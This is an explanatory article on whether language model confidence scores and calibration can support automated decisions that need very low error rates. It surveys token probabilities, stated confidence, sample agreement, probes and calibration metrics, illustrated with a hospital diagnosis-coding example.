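# Can language model confidence support decisions that require very low error rates?

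## What a very low error rate demands of a confidence score

In selective prediction, an automatic system decides the cases it is likely to get right and leaves the rest to a person. Chow published the basic rule in 1970 for programs that sort inputs into classes. Interest has grown with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they get most answers right on many kinds of office and clinical work, and organizations don't want to pay people to check every answer.

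A language model reads a case and gives an answer. Some procedure then attaches a confidence score, which can be any number meant to rise with the chance that the answer is correct. The operator compares the score with a fixed cut-off. If the score reaches it, the answer takes effect and no one reviews it; otherwise, a person reviews the case.

Errors among the accepted answers are the concern because they go straight into a patient's record or a payment. The operator can tolerate one such error in a thousand for some decisions, but perhaps only one in a hundred thousand for others.

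### Four quantities on ten cases

Here are ten invented cases in order of score.

| Score | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

The model gets three of the ten wrong, so its base error rate, the error rate when it answers every case, is 30%. The threshold is the score at or above which the operator accepts an answer without human review. At a threshold of 0.90, the operator accepts six answers, so the acceptance rate, the share of cases accepted automatically, is 60%. One of those six is wrong, so the accepted error rate, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is about 17%. Researchers usually call the acceptance rate "coverage" and the accepted error rate "selective risk". For a score s and threshold τ, *Aligning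 Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) in effect defines them as P(s ≥ τ) and P(wrong | s ≥ τ).

A threshold of 0.96 accepts three answers, all of them right. Lowering it to 0.95 accepts a fourth answer, which is wrong, and raises the accepted error rate to 25%. The stricter threshold does better here, but a stricter threshold can also do worse. Lonkar (2026) shows formally in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that raising the threshold can never raise the acceptance rate, but doesn't necessarily lower the accepted error rate. Whether the error rate falls depends on which scores the wrong answers receive.

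In two studies of real systems, confidence scores helped reduce errors, but the remaining error rates were still more than a hundred times higher than 1 in 1,000. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports a base error rate of 28.5% on a held-out sample. After a checking step that accepted 72.3% of the system's predictions, the error rate among accepted predictions was 15.6%. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, in which the system reads a patient's record and returns one of four verdicts with a stated confidence. On the half of the cases used to choose thresholds, base error rates ranged from 24% to 34%. When each system kept only the 50% of verdicts it was most confident in, 16% to 26% of those were still wrong.

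### Where the target comes from

Very low targets usually come from a ratio of costs. Suppose review costs c, an uncaught error costs L, and a given answer is correct with probability q. Accepting the answer costs (1 − q)L on average. Reviewing it costs c, if the reviewer never errs. Accepting is therefore cheaper only when

1 − q < c / L.

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $50,000, c / L is 0.0001, so the operator should automate only the cases where the chance of error is below 1 in 10,000.

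This is Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) sets the cost of an error to 1 and the cost of declining to c, so the rule is to decline whenever the probability of the best answer is at most 1 − c. The paper also points out that applying the rule only requires knowing whether the probability is above that threshold. If c is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. If c is 0.0001, the threshold rises to 0.9999, and a confidence score must separate an answer with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being wrong, which should be declined, from one with a 1 in 20,000 chance, which should be accepted.

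Human reviewers make mistakes too, which loosens the limit. Lonkar gives reviewed cases a residual error rate r. Review then costs c + rL, and accepting is cheaper when 1 − q < r + c / L. If 1 reviewed case in 1,000 still comes out wrong, the limit in the example rises from 1 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000. If 1 in 100 does, the limit is about 1 in 100 and the 5-dollar review fee hardly matters. An operator who sets a very tight target without measuring the reviewers' error rate may be holding the machine to a standard that the reviewers don't meet. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review succeeds 90% of the time. No system's accepted verdicts did better than that, so no threshold could raise the combined success rate of machine and reviewers above 90%. They also warn that r is not constant, because the cases a threshold sends to reviewers may be the hard ones.

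One approach is to tell the model the penalty for an error and let it decide when to decline. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes test instructions that tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering then has a positive expected score exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 9 points at t = 0.9 and would be 9,999 points for the 1 in 10,000 limit.

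Models have been bad at acting on such instructions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised the penalty until frequent abstention was the best strategy, but the frontier models they tested almost never abstained. This weakness may not last, since *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a training method meant to make models adapt to a target in the prompt. A threshold outside the model still has an advantage, because the operator can set it, test it and then leave it unchanged.

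### One decision, many steps

The cost L applies to the result that takes effect, which often depends on more than one answer. An agent, a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, may need a hundred correct steps to produce one correct result. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) sets out the simplest model, in which each step succeeds independently with probability p and errors are never corrected. All t steps then succeed with probability p^t, which for 100 steps is 37% if each step is 99% reliable and 90% if each is 99.9% reliable.

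For a 100-step task to fail only once in 1,000 times, each step can fail only about once in 100,000 times. The score must also measure confidence in what the decision depends on. In Lonkar's example of a bank statement, high confidence in every character does not imply high confidence that an amount belongs in the debit column.

Errors are rarely independent, and correlation between them can raise or lower the chance that a whole run succeeds, even if the error rate per step stays the same. When a run has 100 steps that each fail 1% of the time, 99% of runs succeed if all the failures fall in the same runs, 37% succeed if failures are independent, and none succeed if no two failures ever fall in the same run. At 0.1% per step, the range is much narrower, from 90% to 99.9%, and independence gives a result almost at the bottom of it. Success can't fall below the bottom of the range because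 the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the steps' separate chances of failure. Dividing the target error rate for the whole run by the number of steps therefore gives a safe limit for each step however the errors are correlated, as long as every step's actual error rate is as low as assumed.

That last condition fails in practice. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. The researchers then edited the conversation history. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as they planted more. Models that reason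 at length before answering did not become more error-prone after earlier mistakes, and the best of these, GPT-5, managed over 2,100 steps in a single turn. The extra drop after earlier errors may therefore be mostly limited to models run in the older way, without such reasoning. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) nevertheless reports that mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Those agents were far less than 99.9% accurate, so the size of the fall may not apply to better ones. Even so, an error rate measured on short tasks probably should not be used in the formula for long ones.

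Correcting errors during a run can limit how much they compound. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use a toy model in which each step has a 3% chance of corrupting the run, and a corrupted run has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If corrupted runs also have a 25% chance per step of being repaired, about 60% survive. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports achieving the result in its title by splitting the task into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors along the way. Not every task can be divided this way, and agents often miss chances to recover. Wang, Wen and colleagues used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, there was evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it.

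### A running example

Suppose a hospital group has a system that assigns a diagnosis code to each of 100,000 clinical notes a month. The system assigns the wrong code to 5% of them, and the group hopes to accept 80,000 notes a month without review. A review costs $5 and a wrong code costs $5,000 on average, so the target is 1 wrong code per 1,000 accepted notes. If the system instead filled in twenty fields per note, and a note counted as wrong if any field was wrong, each field would need an error rate of about 1 in 20,000.

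The model then makes 5,000 errors a month, of which the target allows 80 among the accepted notes. The other 4,920 must all fall in the 20,000 notes that go to people. In other words, the score has to push 98.4% of all errors into the lowest fifth of the notes. In general, for acceptance rate a, target α and base error rate e, the share of errors that must go to review is

1 − aα / e.

The orthopaedic system sent 27.7% of its predictions to review and caught 60.4% of its errors that way. To reach an error rate of 1 in 1,000 while accepting the same share of predictions, it would have needed to catch 99.7% of its errors.

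A target of this kind limits only the average risk, so it can allow notes that the cost rule, which limits the risk of each case, would send to review. Suppose 75,000 of the accepted notes each have a 1 in 2,500 risk of error and the other 5,000 each have a 1 in 100 risk. The expected number of errors is 30 plus 50, which exactly meets the target. Yet each of those 5,000 notes has an expected loss of 50 dollars, which a 5-dollar review would have avoided. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best way to accept as many cases as possible under a limit on the average risk is again to use a cut-off on each case's risk, but that this cut-off is at least as high as the target and often higher. A hospital that cares about the riskiest accepted note as well as the monthly total therefore needs the case-level limit too.

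### The argument in four premises

The case for letting the system act alone on these notes rests on four premises.

1. The score still distinguishes between cases near certainty, so that a note with a 1 in 100 chance of error gets a lower score than one with a 1 in 10,000 chance.
2. The top scores are calibrated, meaning that of the answers scored 99.9%, 99.9% are correct; or, failing that, the score at least ranks the errors last.
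3. The operator can certify the accepted error rate from labelled cases, for instance with conformal methods, which derive statistical guarantees from such cases.
4. The notes in deployment resemble the labelled ones, with no shift in the patients, the model or the way it produces its scores.

If all four hold, the conclusion follows, give or take whatever chance of failure the certificate allows. They are not all equally necessary.

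The two halves of premise 2, calibration and ranking, can replace each other, but relying on ranking alone makes premise 3 more important. With perfect calibration, the operator could set the threshold at 0.999 and know that at most 1 accepted answer in 1,000 would be wrong on average. Franc and colleagues show that ranking cases correctly by risk is enough for the best policy, and Luo and colleagues stress that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for separating right answers from wrong ones. But a ranking doesn't show where to set the threshold, so the operator has to find it using labelled cases. Calibration also requires labelled cases, to check that answers scored 0.999 are right 99.9% of the time.

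Premise 3 is enough for safety, even without premises 1 and 2. If the score is coarse or ranks badly, few or no thresholds will pass a sound test, and people will keep reading most of the notes. The hospital will save little or nothing, but no patient will be worse off. A good enough model would also make the first two premises unnecessary. Once the base error rate is below 1 in 1,000, the operator can accept everything without a score, though it still has to prove that the rate is that low.

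Premise 4 has no such substitute. The hospital can keep labelling a sample of the notes it accepts, in effect repeating the certification every month, but by the time it detects a change this way, the wrong codes are already in the records.

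## Where the confidence score comes from and how finely it distinguishes near certainty

To meet the first premise, a score must distinguish an answer that is 99% likely to be right from one that is 99.99% likely to be right. A score can fail by giving both answers the same value, or by giving them different values for reasons unrelated to error, such as the number of ways to phrase the answer.

Seven kinds of confidence score are in common use, and one trivia question can illustrate each. The question, from *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026), is which American-born Sinclair won the Nobel Prize for Literature in 1930. The answer is Sinclair Lewis, but a model might well pick Upton Sinclair, another American novelist. All the scores for this question below are invented.

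### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the question comes with four options and Sinclair Lewis is option B. The simplest score is the probability of the token "B", say 0.90. The other three letters share 0.03, and the remaining 0.07 goes to tokens that aren't options, such as "The". Dividing 0.90 by the total for the four letters, 0.93, gives a score of about 0.97.

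Xie and colleagues tested this correction on five open models ranging in size from 4 to 30 billion parameters (learned numbers). They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across seven tasks, the correction raised the average AUROC of Gemma-3-4B from 0.54 to 0.75 but made almost no difference for GLM-4-9B.

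Most answers are longer than one letter. Multiplying the probabilities of all their tokens gives the probability of that exact wording, which falls as answers get longer. At 0.97 per token, a twelve-token answer scores 0.69. Length normalization corrects for this by averaging the logarithms of the T token probabilities:

exp((log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T).

The length-normalized score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so an answer whose tokens all have a probability of 0.97 scores 0.97 at any length. But averaging can hide serious doubt about a single token. If "Lewis" has a probability of 0.60 in a twelve-token answer and every other token has 0.999, the product is 0.59 but the length-normalized score is 0.96.

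Both scores have enough decimal places to separate 0.99 from 0.9999, but token probabilities mix variation in wording with uncertainty about meaning, as the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out. If the model puts 0.55 on starting its answer with "Sinclair" and 0.40 on starting with "It was", the short answer "Sinclair Lewis" has a probability of at most 0.55, even if the model would never name anyone else. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the average log-probability per token differed by only about 0.05 between right and wrong answers, which is about a 5% difference in probability per token, and the two distributions overlapped heavily.

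When a model reasons before answering, its own text has usually already named Lewis by the time it writes "B", so the probability of "B" largely measures how well the letter follows from that text. *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with reasoned ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. In all seven models tested, including GPT-4o, reasoning moved the probability of the chosen letter toward 1, and more so for wrong answers than for right ones. The letter's probability still carried some information. In one example, a coherent but mistaken argument led to a wrong letter with a probability of 94%, whereas correct reasoning typically produced more than 99%.

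*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model that handles images and text reasoned and answered several times, with its earlier answers still in its context. After one round, the model assigned its answer a probability close to 1. A score of 0.9999 that follows written reasoning may therefore show only that the answer is consistent with that reasoning.

### The model's probability that its answer is true

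A second query can get around the problem of wording. The operator shows the model the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The score is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.96 and "No" has a probability of 0.01, the score is 0.99. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula with "True" and "False". The score now depends on the same two tokens regardless of how the model phrased its answer.

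These scores also have many decimal places, but they tend to cluster near 0 or 1. When Xie and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on trivia questions, only about 6% of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.9, while 69% scored 0.9 or more. Only 54% of the answers were right, so more than a fifth of those scoring 0.9 or more must have been wrong. The researchers attribute the clustering to reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good outputs, because it keeps adding probability to whatever earns even slightly more reward. Further training on worked examples spread the scores out, and only about 17% then reached 0.9. It is unknown whether the spread-out scores can separate 99% from 99.99%, because the researchers checked accuracy in ten groups of equal size, each too large to show such a small difference.

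The scores don't behave like probabilities either. Only one of four options can be right, so a model's confidence scores for the four should add up to 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the average totals ranged from about 198% to 315% when the conversation presented the answer as the model's own, and from about 135% to 243% when it presented the answer as the user's. So a score of 0.999 for Lewis doesn't guarantee a score below 0.001 for Upton Sinclair.

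### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, which researchers call verbalized confidence. The operator adds a line to the prompt requesting a percentage, the model writes a number such as "95", and a program extracts it.

A whole number from 0 to 100 can't express the difference between 99.9% and 99.99%, and models use only a small part of that scale. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on about 3,100 questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. No model used more than 28 of the 101 numbers. GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and about a fifth of those answers were wrong. If the hospital's system behaved like Gemini, about 68,000 of the 100,000 monthly notes would score 100. Even a threshold of 100 would accept them all, so if their error rate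 were too high, the hospital would have to send every note to review.

Asking a model for a more precise score probably won't help. Dai and Wang found that scores on a 0–20 scale separated right answers from wrong ones better than scores on a 0–100 scale in every model they tested. A 60–100 scale made the scores bunch more tightly near the top, and on unusual scales such as 0–73, most scores were still multiples of five. They suspect that models favor numbers that are common in their training text. They did not test scales finer than 0–100, such as 0–10,000.

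An operator with access to token probabilities can use them to calculate a finer score. Suppose the model writes "95", where the first digit had a 0.9 probability of being 9 and 0.1 of being 8, and the second had a 0.8 probability of being 5 and 0.2 of being 0. The expected values are 8.9 tens and 4 units, so the score becomes 93.0. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that this method made scores 80 to 200 times finer. With ordinary stated numbers, no threshold rejected between 23.6% and 39.7% of cases, so reaching 98% accuracy meant rejecting 39.7%. With the finer scores, rejecting 28.1% was enough. Even at 98% accuracy, the error rate is still twenty times what the hospital's target allows.

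Smaller models' scores cluster near the maximum even more. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and pass marks in advance and put 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the models gave 95 or higher confidence to 91.7% of their answers. The figure was between 87% and 97% for six models and 72.4% for the seventh. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, so the few lower scores contained some information, but most answers were tied or nearly tied at the maximum.

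Replacing the numbers with ten verbal categories didn't help. With the verbal categories, five of the models got fewer than 5% of the questions right, apparently because that prompt disrupted their answering. Cacioli used one short prompt for each format and had the models always choose the most probable token, so other prompts or settings might give more varied scores.

Changing the format can also change the model's apparent confidence. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) collected 15,000 stated scores from five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and 13,121 were 90 or more. They also let the models answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and none for passing. Under those rules, passing is the better choice only if the chance of being right is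 below two thirds, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90. Scores from the different formats barely correlated.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) examines, within one model, Qwen3-4B, why confidence is less accurate when expressed in numbers than in words. The model was given 450 short stories, such as one about a pencil in one of three boxes. In 300 of them, the clues left the answer open. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these when it completed a sentence with a word such as "is" or "might", in 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and in 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5.

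The researchers then looked for features (patterns of internal activity) that push the model toward wording that expresses certainty or uncertainty. When they suppressed the 20 strongest uncertainty features, correct expressions of uncertainty fell from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the 20 strongest certainty features changed nothing. Certainty therefore seems to be this model's default, which a small group of uncertainty features overrides when the clues are incomplete. Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording but only 1 of 241 errors in numerical scores, because the model already put an average probability of 95% on the top score. If other models work the same way, a top score may show only that nothing triggered the override. We would then not expect the score to differ between a 99% case and a 99.99% case.

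Results from models this small may not hold for frontier models. In Dai and Wang's tests, GPT-5.2's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.88, well above that of any of Cacioli's seven models, though on different questions. Its scores were still coarse, and it gave one of the same three scores for 85% of its answers.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Another approach is to ask the question several times, with a setting that lets the model choose less probable tokens, and count how often each answer appears. If nine of ten samples name Lewis and one names Upton Sinclair, the score for Lewis is 0.9.

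Ten samples allow only eleven possible values, and the top one covers a wide range. If the model gives some other answer with probability p each time, it produces ten matching answers in a row with probability (1 − p)^10. That is 5% when p is 0.26, so ten unanimous samples are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that answers otherwise 26% of the time. With n unanimous samples, the limit is

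1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or about 3 / n once n is large. Getting it down to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 samples, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

Distinguishing 99% from 99.99% takes somewhat fewer samples. If a model names Lewis 99% of the time, ten samples will all match in 90% of attempts. At 99.99%, they will all match in 99.9% of attempts, so ten samples hardly distinguish the two. With 300 samples, the figures are 5% and 97%. But the hospital would have to run its model 30 million times a month, and it would only learn how consistent the answers are. A model that learned the wrong fact in training could give the same wrong answer, Upton Sinclair, all 300 times.

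Counting matches also requires a rule for what counts as the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups samples by meaning. A second model checks whether each answer implies the other, and if both do, they go into one group. "Sinclair Lewis" and "It was Sinclair Lewis" then count together. In its simplest form, the score is the entropy of the group shares f:

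−Σ f log f.

The score is 0.33 when nine samples give Lewis and one gives Upton Sinclair, and 0, the most confident value, when all ten give Lewis. Every unanimous set of samples scores 0, so although grouping removes the problem of wording, it doesn't make the score any finer near certainty.

Grouping also doesn't help when several different answers are right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six right answers. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, but its average agreement score fell from 51.3 to 35.9. A confidence score based on semantic entropy fell from 60.8 to 45.2. The model's estimate of the probability that a given answer was true fell much less, from 79.2 to 75.4, because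 the model judged one answer instead of choosing among several. Similarly, if a clinical note allows more than one acceptable code, a correct code could get a low agreement score and go to review unnecessarily.

Despite these limits, agreement was the most informative signal in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison. They grouped answers to 842 test questions by score and calculated resolution, the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy of 28%. A score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would have had a resolution of 0.20. Agreement among ten samples reached 0.064, twice the 0.032 of stated confidence. Agreement is therefore useful for separating answers that are likely to be correct from those that are not, but this result doesn't show that it can make fine distinctions above 99%.

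### Probes trained on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing text. To build one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations at a chosen layer and token, and label each answer right or wrong. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that

1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b)))

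is close to 1 for the activations a of right answers and close to 0 for those of wrong ones. For the Nobel question, the probe would read the activations at the last token of "Sinclair Lewis" and return, say, 0.97.

Probes can detect information that the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), also by Cacioli, tested several signals from Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, the entropy of the first token's probabilities had 0.701, and probes at six positions ranged from 0.619 to 0.837. The paper also lists 0.999 for ten repeated samples, but that result is based on the number of correct samples, which operators can't count in deployment because they have no answer key.

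Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence that matched its success rate over ten samples. The planned version failed, but a later, exploratory version raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.774. However, the model's accuracy on the trivia questions fell by 7.5 points, and it now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. The scores therefore ranked answers better overall but gave even less detail at the top, where only 77% of the answers marked 95% were right.

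What a probe detects depends on the labels used to train it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) built 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted wrong results in earlier steps of the conversation. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. Probes distinguished corrupted conversations from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case. The same probes could not predict whether a mistake in the text the model had read would make its final answer wrong, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53. The models' stated confidence was concentrated at the two ends of its scale, and the error rates at both ends were indistinguishable.

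A probe's predictions may also depend more on the question than on the model. Ghosh and colleagues used probes to predict whether ten samples would disagree. At the earliest layer where this worked for factual questions, a simple classifier using only the words of the question did at least as well in 9 of 11 comparisons. Deeper layers can still contain information about errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), stated confidence and token probabilities ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76. A probe separated the errors that the model caught on a second look from those it missed with an AUROC of 0.892.

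A probe produces a continuous score, so it can give one note 0.99 and another 0.9999. But it needs examples of errors to learn that difference. A set of 1,000 notes that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of error has about a 90% chance of containing no errors. Above the range where its training data contain errors, the probe's score comes from the shape of the fitted curve, not from observed errors.

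### Which scores an operator can obtain

| Score | Access needed | Extra work per case |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token or length-normalized probability | Token probabilities | None |
| Probability that the answer is true | Token probabilities | One short query |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens |
| Agreement | Text only | Ten or more answers |
| Semantic entropy | Text, plus a model that compares meanings | Ten or more answers and the comparisons |
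| Probe | Activations, plus labelled answers for training | Very little |

An operator that runs a model on its own computers can obtain all of these. A customer of a closed model gets only what the provider returns, which normally excludes activations and may exclude token probabilities. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user could get them from those two models with reasoning switched off, but not when also requiring a fixed data format. Under those restrictions, a hospital that wanted both reasoning and a fixed format for its diagnosis codes would have had to rely on stated confidence or repeated samples.

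## Calibration near certainty

A hospital that can only ask its model for a number needs that number to be true. A score s is calibrated if, for every value p that it takes,

P(right | s = p) = p.

A score can be calibrated even if it doesn't distinguish between notes. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a constant score equal to the overall accuracy, which is perfectly calibrated. If the hospital's system is right on 95% of notes and gives every note a score of 0.95, the score is calibrated, but no threshold can separate the notes more likely to be wrong from the rest.

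### Three measures and what they hide

Few answers share exactly the same score, so researchers sort answers into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare each bin's average confidence, conf(b), with its accuracy, acc(b). The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers n_b in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|.

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin:

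MCE = max |acc(b) − conf(b)|.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p in each answer and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p − y)².

Lower is better on all three measures. Reporting the true chance of being right gives the best Brier score on average. But *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) points out that the Brier score measures more than calibration. Always reporting 95% and being right 95% of the time gives a score of 0.0475, while always reporting 25% and being right 25% of the time gives 0.1875, even though both are equally well calibrated.

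All three can look excellent even when the highest confidence values are badly wrong. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers. It states 99.9% confidence for 9,000 of them, gets 99% of those right, and is perfectly calibrated on the rest. The 0.9-point gap affects nine tenths of the answers, so the ECE is about 0.8% and the MCE is 0.9%. But an operator who accepts every answer given at 99.9% expects 9 errors and gets 90, ten times the stated rate.

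The Brier score barely reflects the problem either. Stating 99.9% instead of 99% raises it by less than 1% on those 9,000 answers. Logarithmic loss is −log of the probability given to the actual outcome. It rises by 25% because it penalizes a wrong answer much more heavily at 99.9% than at 99%. For a target error rate of 1 in 1,000, the most direct check is the ratio of the actual error rate to the stated one among accepted answers.

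Wide bins can hide the problem completely. If the model in the example instead stated 91% for the other 1,000 answers and got 99.1% of them right, both groups would fall in the bin from 90% to 100%, where the average confidence and the accuracy would both equal 99.01%. The ECE would be exactly zero, but the error rate among answers accepted at 99.9% would still be ten times too high. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) describes the same kind of cancellation when a model is overconfident on some types of input and underconfident on others that get the same score.

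Changing the bins doesn't always change the ECE. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), the decision model Laya had an ECE of 0.214 with 10, 15 or 20 bins, and with bins of equal size. Laya was underconfident in every bin, and when all the gaps have the same sign, the ECE is the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that high accuracy also makes a low ECE easy to get. A model that is right 99.5% of the time and always states 100% has an ECE of only 0.5%, but its error rate is five times the hospital's target of 0.1%.

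### From token probabilities to stated confidence

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) made calibration a standard topic in deep learning. It found that the neural networks of the time were systematically overconfident and that adjusting a single number removed much of the problem. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, found that large language models could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the model's token probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining, when it had only learned to predict text, but much less so after post-training, which turned it into an assistant.

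Those last two findings mostly concern token probabilities, which operators of the newest models often can't get. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude models have never returned them, that Gemini models stopped returning them at version 3.0 Pro, and that OpenAI cut the number of alternative tokens it shows from 20 to 5. Recent studies of frontier models therefore mostly test stated confidence. The model writes this confidence as part of its answer, so damage to its token probabilities doesn't necessarily affect what it states, and post-training could even improve stated confidence.

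### The case that frontier models are now well calibrated

Stated confidence has improved a great deal in some model families. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them give a probability from 0 to 100. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model that guessed among four options and stated 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875.

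Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 scored by a person with internet access and one minute per question. Claude Opus improved from 0.191 in version 4.1 to 0.149 in 4.5 and 0.103 in 4.6, and the Sonnet models improved similarly. However, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models. Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, which creates extra reviews for an operator but is safer than overconfidence.

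The two leading models, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tied on Brier score, but Opus gained about twice as much from varying its confidence. Opus was right 76% of the time, so always stating 76% would have given it a score of 0.182. Gemini was right 83% of the time, and always stating 83% would have given it 0.143. Some of Opus's gain comes from stating low confidence on unknowable questions, which helps send the right cases to people but is little evidence of the reliability of answers stated at 99%. The ECE was 6.9% for Opus and 8.6% for Gemini, against 5.3% for the person.

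The best-looking calibration result at the top of a confidence scale comes from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026). Models had to fill in a stretch of steps removed from each of 200 equational proofs and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A program checked the steps, so no one had to judge whether an answer was close enough. At level 5, GPT-5.2's accuracy was within 0.008 of the expected value. Claude Opus 4.5 was off by 0.05 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.12, whereas the weakest models were off by 0.7 to 0.9 in typical bins.

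However, the researchers chose 95% as the expected value for level 5, so GPT-5.2 was right either 94.2% or 95.8% of the time at that level. The prompt had described level 5 as perfect confidence, and the gap from 100% is about 5 points. An operator who accepted all of these answers would get around 50 errors per thousand, fifty times the hospital's target. GPT-5.2's worst level was off by 0.5.

*Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found good calibration in still newer models. Nineteen models judged whether each of 198 portraits was a photograph or AI-generated. Among the 14 models tested in June 2026, average confidence exceeded accuracy by up to 29 points. Average confidence was within 6 points of accuracy for all five models released in July, and within 0.1 points for GPT-5.6-sol. Claude Fable 5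 and GPT-5.6-sol also had the best (lowest) Brier scores, 0.070 and 0.073, compared with 0.098 for the best June model.

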